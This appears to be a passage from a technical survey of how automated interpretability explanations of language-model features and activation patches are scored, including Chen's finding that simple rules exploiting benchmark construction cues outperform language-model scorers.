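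In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but randomised the autoencoder. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, and another kept them close to their random starting points. Labels for these baselines scored about 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

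These results mean that an explainer can predict accurate labels from the vector even if the features have little to do with learned computation. Reporting scores separately for high-entropy features would help, since such features rarely get accurate labels in random networks.

### Describing what a feature does

Other labels describe a feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Neither fact fully describes the feature, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

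They propose two ways to get such labels. The first, VocabProj, passes the feature's vector v directly through the last step of the target model:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm rescales the model's final state, and the matrix W_U then converts it into a score for every token. The feature most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores in w and most strongly suppresses those with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random snippets and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description, and neither method requires finding text on which the feature is active.

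Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For inputs, a language model used the description to write sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated the feature more on average. For outputs, they amplified the feature while the target model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features. A judge then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

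Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, and output-centred descriptions generally did better on the output test, with differences of up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining them usually gave the best results on both. In a manual comparison of the two kinds of description for 100 features that had passed both tests, 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in another 23%, the two described different but compatible aspects of the feature.

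The words a feature promotes are often a good clue to the words that activate it. For one set of Gemma features, combining VocabProj and TokenChange came within 3.5 points of the text-based descriptions on the input test. The target model can get the promoted words from the vector, which may explain part of SelfIE's success without training.

Output-centred labels would make the feature task a better test of how much information an explainer has about the model, because they describe an effect that the activating texts don't determine. But VocabProj works less well in early layers, where many later steps can still change a feature's effect, and both methods do poorly on features that are hard to put into words, such as those that track position. The labels also describe only the end result, not the steps that lead to it.

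Another option is to train the explainer on a measurement instead of a label. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first trains an explainer on Neuronpedia labels, then has it write several descriptions of each new feature. A language model writes texts to match each description, and further training favours the descriptions whose texts activate the feature most. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the explainer's descriptions passed the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for 68% of features, compared with 49% for the default Neuronpedia labels. On the output test they scored 76%, compared with 69% for the labels, although the training had rewarded only activation on inputs.

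## Scoring a feature description without reading it

Heap and colleagues showed that a description can score well without describing anything the model has learned. In October 2026, Chen reported the more basic problem that simple rules score well on several public data sets without using the description at all. Researchers choose, cut and mark the test texts knowing where a feature is active, so their choices reveal something about the right answers, and Chen's rules rely on this information.

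### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, first used simulation on single neurons of GPT-2 XL, which are individual numbers inside a layer. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and then, as the simulator, used them to predict each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. With a for the true activations and b for the predictions, the simulator score is

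r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)² )

The sums run over all tokens in all test texts, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale.

Test texts are hard to choose because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts with the strongest activations, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*. Paulo and colleagues call this mixture standard in the literature and note that it reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias. Cunningham and colleagues also scored their features on random texts alone, to check that their high scores weren't an artefact of including the most strongly activating texts.

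OpenAI published descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later audited the same descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

### Fuzzing

Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $3,600 using the cheaper form of simulation and $676 using fuzzing, a method the research group EleutherAI introduced in 2024.

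In fuzzing, a language model receives the description and a few short texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens in each text fit the description. If the description is about the tight end position in American football, marks around "tight end" fit, but marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on coaches do not. The marks are on tokens where the feature is active in positive items and on other tokens in negative items. A related method, detection, shows the model the texts without marks and asks which of them activate the feature.

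The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives:

BA = ½ [ Pr₊(yes) + Pr₋(no) ]

With 20 positives and 5 negatives, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

Fuzzing agrees fairly well with other measures. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores across 800 descriptions. Fuzzing also tracked human ratings better than simulation did, at 0.69 against 0.60. However, EleutherAI found early on that its scorers failed badly on the negatives, which are wrongly marked texts, and suspected that the task was too hard.

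The test's designer also has to decide where to put the wrong marks and how many to use. EleutherAI used the average number of marks across all examples, so every negative had the same number of marks, while the number in the positives varied. Anyone who knows that average can identify many of the negatives by counting marks.

### What the marks give away

Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 texts on which the feature is active and 5 on which it isn't. Neuronpedia cut the active texts to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak is on the ninth token, in the centre.

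Chen's rule outputs "yes" if the centre token is marked. Its balanced accuracy is 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. It beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on 312 runs and lost on 59, and beat Llama-3.1-70B on 437 and lost on 23.

These figures depend on marks that Chen rebuilt from the scoring program's public code, because Neuronpedia stored the texts, the activations and the scorers' verdicts, but not the marks. In positives, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in the text. In negatives, it marks a fixed number of randomly chosen positions, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time. The marks therefore fall in the same places in every negative for a feature, and almost never on the centre.

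Chen had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia ran. A wrong guess about the seed would change only the positions of the marks on negatives, so Chen also calculated the rule's score with those positions uniformly random. It would score 0.880, which is still above the language models' average, but it would win on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The drop is about the size one would expect, because negatives have 3.6 marks on average. Random placement would therefore mark the centre of a 17-token text about 21% of the time, and the rule would get each of those texts wrong.

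The mark-count rule doesn't depend on the seed. Neuronpedia describes its negatives as having random tokens highlighted in the same proportion as in the active texts. But the code gives each negative as many marks as the positives have active tokens on average, rounded up, and marks only the more strongly active tokens in the positives. Negatives therefore have 3.6 marks on average and positives 1.9. A rule that answers "yes" unless a text has exactly the negatives' number of marks scores 0.969. The rule needs to know that number, which varies between features, and a language model that judges five texts at a time would have to work it out.

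Chen found similar cues elsewhere, though they take different forms:

| Test items | Best single-position rule | Mark-count rule | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small, 500 features | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default setting, 50 features | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |
| delphi, centred texts, 50 features | 0.994 | 0.935 | – |

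The Gemma runs are newer and use 127-token texts in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule is nearly useless there. The mark counts still differ, at 19.9 on negatives and 9.2 on positives, but this row is based on only 27 runs.

Chen built new items with delphi, EleutherAI's current version of the scoring code. By default, delphi no longer centres the texts, but it always marks position 24 in a 32-token negative. Only 4.3% of positives have a mark there, so a mark at that position suggests a negative. With centring switched on, the positives' peak falls on the same position and this cue disappears. A second fixed mark then shows whether a text is positive or negative, although Chen found that rule only after looking at the data. Delphi also uses the same seed to draw the examples for writing descriptions and those for testing them, so 10 of each feature's 50 test texts had already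 appeared in the prompt that produced its description.

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses detection. It also centres its texts but shows them without marks, so a rule based on marks cannot be applied.

### An upper limit for rules that use only the marks

The best possible score for such rules depends only on how differently the marks are distributed in the two classes. Let s be whatever the rule uses, such as the number of marks. Let p₊(s) be the proportion of positives with the value s, p₋(s) the same for negatives, and g(s) the probability that the rule answers "yes". The rule then says "yes" to a proportion Σ g(s)p₊(s) of positives and Σ g(s)p₋(s) of negatives, so

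BA = ½ ( 1 + Σ g(s) [ p₊(s) − p₋(s) ] )

Since g(s) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the rule always answers "yes" for values that are more common among positives and "no" for all others. The sum then equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ | p₊(s) − p₋(s) |

This gives the bound BA ≤ ½(1 + TV). As an invented example, suppose the items have one, two or three marks:

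| Marks | Positives | Negatives | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | +40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 70% | −50 points |

Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.5, so no rule based on the count can score above 0.75. The rule "yes if there are one or two marks" reaches that limit because it is right on 80% of positives and 70% of negatives. A rule that accepts only one mark is right on 50% of positives and 90% of negatives, so it scores 0.70.

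The same bound implies that if a count rule scores 0.969, the total variation distance between the counts in Neuronpedia's positives and negatives is at least 0.94 on average, so the two distributions hardly overlap. If they were identical, every count rule would score 0.5, and a scorer could do better only by using the text or the description.

### Position and order in simulation

The same centred texts affect simulation scores. A predictor that outputs 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others has an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations on the 500 GPT-2 features. To see why this is so high, suppose a feature is equally active on the centre token of 20 texts and inactive on all other tokens, including every token of 5 further texts. With 17 tokens per text, the predictor would score 0.89. It scores lower on real features because they are also active on neighbouring tokens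 and vary in strength.

For comparison, an open simulator built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.386 on stored texts of this kind, even with the descriptions.

The order of texts in OpenAI's neuron data is another cue, because the files list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. On a sample of 400 neurons, Chen tried predicting 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every token in the rest. This rule scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published simulations, and scored higher on 287 of the neurons. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never had access to the order of the texts, so the result is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited it.

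The rule knows nothing about individual tokens. Its success comes from the fact that some texts activate the neuron much more than others, and Chen measures how much this can contribute. Let η² be the proportion of the variance in activations that lies between texts rather than within them. A predictor that assigned every token its text's true average activation would score exactly η, and no predictor that is constant within each text can do better. On OpenAI's data, η averages 0.288. The full correlation splits into two parts:

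r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, r_b is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average predictions, and η̂ is η computed for the predictions.

Chen used this formula to compare GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of generating text. With the same descriptions and texts, Jev scored 0.197 and led GPT-4 by 0.037. About 0.027 of that came from the second term and 0.010 from the first, so Jev was better mainly at identifying which texts activate a neuron, rather than which tokens. Identifying texts is a legitimate use of a description, and Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons. But a model could also raise its total score by using a cue in the order of the texts, and the total wouldn't show the difference.

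### A scorer trained without descriptions

These rules use only how the items were constructed. To find out how much a trained model can learn without descriptions, Chen trained a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens activate a feature. Chen trained it on Neuronpedia's stored texts for 360 features and tested it on 100 other features.

With descriptions, the encoder scored 0.526. When Chen trained the same encoder without them, it scored 0.438, or 83% of the full model's score. This version still reads the text, so it can learn which kinds of words tend to activate features and where in the text those words tend to be. Much of what it learned was probably position, because the full model's score fell by 63%, to 0.193, when Chen tested it on text cut at random places.

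Chen had planned a different test, which would have missed this. That test gave the fully trained encoder a blank description, and the score dropped to 12% of normal. The drop could mean that the encoder depended heavily on descriptions, or only that it failed on unfamiliar input, since its training included no blank descriptions.

### Whether the cues change the results

A cue in the data does harm only if scorers use it or it changes which features look well explained. There is little sign that language models use the centre cue. In the stored runs of 50 features, Chen found 16 items for each of three language models on which the rule and the correct answer disagreed. Eleven were correctly marked but had no mark on the centre, and the models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. They accepted ordinary positives at similar rates, between 69% and 79%. The other five were negatives with a mark on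 the centre, and the models rejected all of them. Sixteen items per model are too few to rule out a modest influence.

When Paulo and colleagues gave a scorer random descriptions, its median fuzzing score was 0.51, barely above chance. This is some indirect evidence that the scorer did not mostly follow the marks, because a scorer that did would have done well even with random descriptions, provided that the items in that test had similar cues.

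The evidence that the language models used mark counts is less clear. They were more accurate on features where the count rule was more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.3, but features with sharp, isolated activations may be easier for both the models and the rule.

Chen tested whether the position cue changes the ranking of features by comparing Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on the stored texts with those on new text without the cue. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.732. The stored scores had a weaker correlation, 0.512, with the centre rule's scores. By the criterion Chen had fixed in advance, these results did not show that the cue changes the ranking.

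The test result doesn't show that the order is safe either. Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, and the test detected no harm until the position cue's weight reached 0.6, so it would miss a smaller distortion. It also covered only one scorer and one autoencoder.

Even without the position cue, a ranking can be a poor guide to which features have good descriptions. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report that pipeline choices affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does. When they redrew the activating examples at random, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing scores were unreliable even when they only paraphrased the descriptions, with stable differences between features accounting for about a quarter of the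 variance, compared with 86–93% for simulation scores.

The new texts provide the best evidence that descriptions can matter. Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere, and added random passages. The best position rule shared by all features now scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and most of its score came from distinguishing tokens within a passage. The Llama-3.1-8B simulator scored 0.194 with the correct descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. It did no better than a rule that used the true activations to choose the best position for each feature, but the drop in its score with shuffled descriptions shows that it was using the correct ones.

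Jev scored 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new passages. The missing cue may explain part of the drop, but the new passages were also longer and included a larger proportion of random text, so the comparison can't isolate the cue's effect.

### Repairs

Cutting texts at random places is the only repair that Chen both built and tested. An earlier attempt joined four stored excerpts into a longer passage, but this only moved the cue. A rule that predicted activity at the centre of each excerpt scored 0.496, compared with 0.476 for Jev. Recomputing the activations also requires a special start-of-text token in GPT-2's first position, because activations there are unusually large and the autoencoder needs that token. When Chen left it out, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 when it was included.

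For fuzzing, Chen proposes giving each negative the marks of a randomly chosen positive for the same feature, with text lengths matched. Positives and negatives would then have the same distribution of marks, so by the bound above, any rule that uses only marks would have an expected score of 0.5. Chen derived this fix but didn't implement it. It wouldn't remove any cues in the words themselves, such as marks on negatives often falling on words like "the" that few features respond to.

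Chen did not remove the cue created by mixing strong and random texts, but proposes reporting the correlation within texts, r_w, next to the total score. Chen also recommends publishing the score that the best rule that doesn't use the explanation gets on the same items. Chen counts a score as evidence for a description only if it beats that rule and collapses when the descriptions are shuffled.

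*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) judges a feature from the texts that activate it, without using a description, for instance by testing whether a model can spot a non-activating text mixed in with them. This can help compare autoencoders, but it can't grade an explainer, because the explainer's output is the description.

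## Predicting activation patching without the activation

A patching outcome can be scored without a judge or simulator, because the target model's answer either changes or stays the same. For this task, Li and colleagues also trained an explainer without access to activations, a baseline that is missing for feature descriptions. It scored only a few points below the full explainer. For Qwen3-8B, 59.9% of its answers were fully correct, compared with 64.0% for the full explainer.

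### From two prompts to a label

The two sentences in each CounterFact pair share a relation but differ in subject and answer, like the ones about Paris and Rome. Both prompts end with the same six permitted answers, here France, Spain, UK, Italy, Egypt and "unknown". A label for Llama-3.1-8B then takes four steps:

1. Llama processes the Rome prompt. The researchers save its states at "Rome" in the first eight layers and average them into one vector, v.
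2. Llama processes the Paris prompt and answers "France".
3. Llama processes the Paris prompt again, but this time the researchers overwrite its state at "Paris" with v in each of the eight layers. They record the most likely answer.
4. If that answer is "Italy", the label is "the most likely output would change to Italy". If it is still "France", the label is "the output would remain unchanged from France".

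They repeat this for every token and every block of layers (eight layers for Llama, nine for Qwen), then select cases so that the two outcomes are about equally common. Llama's test set has 2,843 changed and 2,757 unchanged cases.

The usual experiment, as *PatchLens* describes it, uses the same three model runs but patches a single layer. Li and colleagues patch a whole block so that enough of the answers change. But Llama may never compute a vector like v at any of the eight layers, so the patch can change an answer by disrupting the computation, regardless of what v contains about Rome. This disruption probably depends mostly on the patch's location, which would help a predictor given the location but not the vector.

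The explainer receives the Paris prompt, the location and v, but not the target's original answer. In one version of the question, the vector "is added" to the token, but the experiment replaces the token's state, so the explainer has to learn the question's meaning from the labels.

Each answer has two parts, a verdict (changed or unchanged) and a word. Li and colleagues score them in three ways. Exact match requires both parts to be right. Content match requires only the word. Has-changed F1 covers only the verdict, and averages this quantity over the two classes:

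F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the class "changed", TP counts the changed cases the explainer identified, FP the unchanged cases it called changed, and FN the changed cases it missed. On a balanced test set, an explainer that flips a coin scores about 50 out of 100, and one that always gives the same answer scores about 33.

If the label is "change to Italy", predicting "change to Spain" gets only the verdict (changed or unchanged) right, and predicting "unchanged from Italy" gets only the word right. In unchanged cases, the word is the target's original answer, so the explainer still has to predict the target's answer to the Paris prompt.

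### Scores with and without the activation

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no activation | 59.9 | 76.5 | 68.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no layer | 65.0 | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| | Qwen3-8B, no token | 63.9 | 79.4 | 71.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, with activation | 54.1 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 24.4 | 18.8 |
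| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 77.5 | 54.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, no activation | 45.2 | 73.9 | 50.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, no layer | 49.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, no token | 47.3 | 76.1 | 53.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B, with activation | 41.7 | 75.1 | 47.6 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.2 | 31.4 | 7.0 |

The activation does help, since removing it worsens every measure by 2.4 to 4.1 points. The standard errors for trained explainers are 0.3 to 0.4 points for the Qwen target and 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama. One would expect errors of that size from the choice of test items alone, so they probably don't cover differences between training runs.

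If no floor is subtracted, the no-activation explainer reaches 94% of the full explainer's score on exact match, 95% on has-changed F1 and 97% on content match for Qwen, and 93%, 95% and 93% for Llama. These shares include credit for whatever a trivial predictor would get right, so they don't show that the text is almost sufficient.

Li and colleagues report only one floor, the untrained model, and it is too low to be useful. They describe its verdicts as mostly random, but random verdicts would score about 50. Llama's score of 31.4 is closer to what it would get by always giving the same verdict.

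For exact match, a better floor would be a rule that always predicts "unchanged" and then gives the target's own answer to the Paris prompt. On Llama's test set, this rule would be exactly right in all 2,757 unchanged cases, which are 49.2% of the total, slightly more than the 48.6% scored by the explainer that has the activation. The rule needs the target's original answer, which the explainer doesn't get, but running the target once provides it. The rule contains no information about the effect of patching and would score only about 33 on has-changed F1, yet exact match alone would rank it level with the trained explainer. Qwen's exact class counts are not published, but if its cases were evenly split, the rule would score 50%, well below the explainer's 64.0%.

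Removing the layer or the token from the question makes little difference, and the explainers without the layer score about a point higher on exact match. Li and colleagues suspected that the vector and the text already reveal the layer and the token. To check, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to name the token and block of layers from the prompt and the vector, and it was right 98.7% of the time.

That result limits what we can learn from the layer and token rows. An explainer that loses the words "layers 8 to 15" can still get the same information from v, so its score doesn't measure how much the location helps. The no-activation explainer loses v but still has the location in words. Measuring how much the location helps would require removing both the vector and the location.

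The 98.7% also shows that Llama can extract some information from these vectors when trained to. But the test is easy, because a model can recognise that a vector comes from the word "capital" without knowing whether the sentence was about Paris or Rome.

### What the text and location give away

The published counts for Llama vary widely by location. The table gives the percentage of training cases in which the patch changed the answer. "Original answer" is France in the example, and "other options" covers everything else on the list, including Italy.

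| Patched token | Layers 0–7 | Layers 8–15 | Layers 16–23 | Layers 24–31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the subject ("Paris") | 92% | 82% | 74% | 36% |
| Relation ("is the capital of") | 53% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Original answer in the list | 70% | 96% | 50% | 11% |
| Other options in the list | 32% | 24% | 62% | 55% |

These percentages come from the balanced data, so they don't measure how often such patches change answers in general. But a model can learn from the labels that a patch at "Paris" in the first eight layers nearly always changes the answer, while a patch at "capital" in the last eight almost never does.

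Consider a rule that looks up the token and block in this table and predicts the more common outcome. It uses 16 percentages and needs no language model, apart from knowing that France is the answer for Paris. On Llama's test set it scores about 74 on has-changed F1, while the no-activation explainer scores 73.9. The share for this measure then depends almost entirely on the floor:

| Floor for Llama's has-changed F1 | Value | Share of the no-activation explainer |
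|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95% |
| Always the same verdict | 33 | 92% |
| Coin flip | 50 | 87% |
| Most common outcome at the location | about 74 | about 0% |

In the last row, a fine-tuned language model given the whole Paris prompt predicted the outcomes of Llama's patches no better than a small lookup table. The full explainer scored about 3.5 points higher than the table, and that whole gain could be due to the activation. The equal scores of the fine-tuned model and the table don't prove that the model learned the table's rule, since the two could be right on different items.

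Naming the new answer is harder without the vector. An explainer that knows Paris is in France can work out the original answer and rule it out, which leaves five possibilities. In the example, nothing in the prompt favours Italy over Spain, so the explainer can identify the new answer only from the Rome sentence or a vector computed from it.

The patch location sometimes reveals the new answer too. When a patch at an option other than France changes the answer, the patched option is a good guess for the new one. In the Rome run, the state at "Italy" may mark that option as correct, and copying the state into the Paris run would copy the mark too. Llama's published counts have a separate category for patches at the option matching the new answer, and all 489 test patches in it changed the output. These make up about 17% of all changed test cases, and in each of them the option appears in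 the question in plain text as the patched token.

### How often the new answer must be right

The scores put a rough lower limit on how often an explainer names the new answer correctly. Let E be the exact match, u and c the proportions of unchanged and changed cases, and r the proportion of correct verdicts. Two assumptions are needed. One is that r is the same in both classes and about equal to has-changed F1. The other is that the explainer always knows the original answer, so that every correct "unchanged" verdict counts as an exact match. Unchanged cases then contribute u·r, and the rest of E has to come from changed cases. Among the changed cases with a correct verdict, the proportion with the correct new answer is

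g = (E − u·r) / (c·r)

For Llama without the activation, this is (0.452 − 0.492 × 0.739) / (0.508 × 0.739), or about 24%. The Qwen figures below assume an even split.

| Target | g without activation | g with activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 60% |

Picking at random from the five remaining answers would give 20%. Llama's score is therefore consistent with almost pure guessing, but the Qwen explainer must have named the new answer in more than half of these cases without access to the Rome sentence. Patched options probably explain some of this, and "unknown" may be a common result when a patch disrupts the subject.

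If an explainer sometimes gets the original answer wrong, g has to be higher than in the table. For example, if Llama named the original answer correctly in only 80% of its correct "unchanged" verdicts, g would be 43% without the activation and 46% with it. If an explainer's verdicts were more accurate on unchanged cases than on changed ones, g could be lower.

In each of these calculations the activation adds only about 3 points. This is surprisingly little, because an explainer that could reliably tell from v that the patch came from Rome should be able to choose Italy from the list. The gain may be small partly because only 29% of Llama's changed training cases involve a patch at the subject. A vector from "of" or "Spain" contains only the information about "Rome" that attention has moved to that token. Averaging over eight layers may blur this information further.

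### Explainers built from the other model

Li and colleagues also trained each model to explain the other, with the activation included. On exact match, both cross-model explainers scored lower than the explainer that started from the target's own weights but received no activation. The scores were 54.1 versus 59.9 for the Qwen target and 41.7 versus 45.2 for the Llama target.

The comparison may understate the vector's value, because a model may be unable to read another model's activations. Li and colleagues compared activations on the same text and found an average similarity of 0.1% between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, against 97% between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen explainer therefore has to learn Llama's activation format from the patching examples. If it learned nothing about that format, its score of 41.7 would be the score of a cross-model explainer without activations.

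The one exception to the pattern is has-changed F1 for the Llama target, where the Qwen explainer scored 75.1 and the no-activation Llama explainer scored 73.9. Both scores have a standard error of 0.6, so the difference could be due to chance, but the Qwen explainer was at least no worse at judging whether a patch would change Llama's answer. It was worse at naming the answer, with a content match of 47.6 against 50.8.

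This split makes sense if the two parts of the task require different information. Any model can learn from the labels which locations matter. To name the answer, an explainer must often predict what Llama outputs for the Paris prompt, including its errors, and a near-copy of Llama has an advantage in doing so.

### Regularities or simulation

Two things could explain how well the no-activation explainer does. It may have learned regularities in the data, such as the effect of location and the most likely replacement answers. Or it may simulate the target, using its nearly identical weights to recompute the activations on the Paris prompt.

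The lookup table supports the first account, at least for Llama's verdicts. So does research on a simpler task. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, fine-tuned models to report values from their own computation, such as the activation of a given neuron at a given word. On unseen text, the reports correlated well with the true values. They then replaced the value while the model was running and checked whether the report changed to match.

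For values in late layers, at tokens before the last one, the correlation fell to chance. The models had learned to infer the value from other signals in the context, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. However, correlations reached 0.86 for some early-layer values close to the question. The researchers also tested the model with the fine-tuned weights switched off while it read the text, so that it processed the text exactly as the original model would. Accuracy on ordinary text stayed about the same, but even the early-layer results fell to chance.

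These models had the relevant value in their own computation, but training them on correct answers didn't make them use it. We therefore can't assume that an explainer that starts from the target's weights will use the corresponding states. Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by including replaced values in the training data, but the improvement did not extend to neurons or layers absent from training. They also note that their test may be too strict, because other parts of a model can compensate when a value is replaced.

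The best evidence for the simulation account is the 0.89 correlation Guo and colleagues found between the effects of patches on a model's answer and on its explanation. Their test used pairs of questions with the same hint but different outcomes, so detecting the hint wasn't enough to succeed. But the test involved changes to the prompt, and a model can in principle process both versions of the text. In the patching task, the no-activation explainer can reconstruct the Paris run but not the patched run, because it has no information about Rome. Simulation could supply the original answer and perhaps some indication of which tokens that answer depends on.

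The scores are consistent with explainers learning to predict whether a patch changes the output largely from the patch's location, and using the target's weights mainly to name the answer. Li and colleagues never varied the weights with the activation absent, so their results can't confirm this.

### Two missing comparisons

One missing comparison is a cross-model explainer without activations, for example Qwen trained to predict Llama's patching outcomes from text and location alone. If it reached the no-activation Llama explainer's exact-match score of 45.2, regularities in the data would be enough to explain that score. If it scored much lower, especially on content, the target's weights would have contributed something another model couldn't learn from the same labels. Comparing it with the existing Qwen explainer would also show whether Llama's vectors improved Qwen's predictions.

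Nobody appears to have published this comparison for patching, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) made it for edited prompts. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other model's. The model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the model trained on its own, so there was no sign of privileged access. This makes the regularities account more plausible for patching, although the tasks differ because a prompt edit, unlike a patch, is visible in the text.

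*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites newer experiments by Karvonen and colleagues in which methods with access to activations again predicted no better than methods without it. The paper also lists benefits of self-explanation that a comparison of final scores would miss, such as needing fewer training examples.

The other missing comparison is a text baseline that is given both prompts. The no-activation explainer's 3 to 4 point deficit may be partly due to the word "Rome" being absent from its input. A baseline with both prompts could predict that Italy is the likely new answer and identify when a patch falls on that option in the list.

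The published counts suggest that treating the new answer's option separately from the other options would raise the lookup table's has-changed F1 for Llama from about 74 to about 82, above the 77.5 of the explainer with the activation. This estimate may be too high, because Llama's counts contain no unchanged cases for that option in any block of layers, and Li and colleagues' table labels the category "changed answer option". If they assigned cases to it after seeing which option the output changed to, the improved rule relies on the outcome it is supposed to predict.

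The choice of model for such a baseline also matters. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the roles of components in circuits that other researchers had already analysed. It appeared to have memorised the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. It did about as well when it designed its own experiments, including patching, as when it received a fixed set of results. No model is likely to have memorised individual outcomes for Llama's blocks of layers, but one trained on the interpretability literature may already have learned that early patches at the subject tend to matter. Training a smaller text model on the labels would make it easier to tell how much of that knowledge comes from the patching data.

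## Predicting the effect of changes to the prompt

When researchers change the prompt instead of an activation, an explainer can use only the text of the prompt and the proposed change to predict what the target model will do. The open questions are whether an explainer initialized from the target's weights predicts better than a different model, and whether giving the explainer activations as well as text improves its predictions.

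Explainers that work from the input alone are older than the research on language models. Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a network to estimate Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features by averaging the effect of each feature over all combinations of the others. Calculating them directly takes many runs of the model. As *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) describes the method, the network g receives only the input x and returns one number per feature. A weighted least-squares loss fits these numbers to the model's outputs with different features removed, under the constraint

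Σ gᵢ(x) = v(N) − v(∅)

where v(N) is the output with all features present and v(∅) the output with none. On tables and images, the estimates were accurate and orders of magnitude faster than direct calculation. Since speed is the purpose, it doesn't matter that g never reads the model's internal computation. It would matter if someone took the accuracy of g as evidence that it did.

### Removing a hint

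Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how each model's exam answers would change without a hint. No explainer receives an activation here, so an explainer built from the other model is an input-only baseline trained on the same labels. These are the results from February 2026:

| Target | Explainer | Exact match | Has-changed F1 | Content match | Exact ÷ content |
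|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 92% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81% |
| | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 | 85% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 84% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 | 52% |

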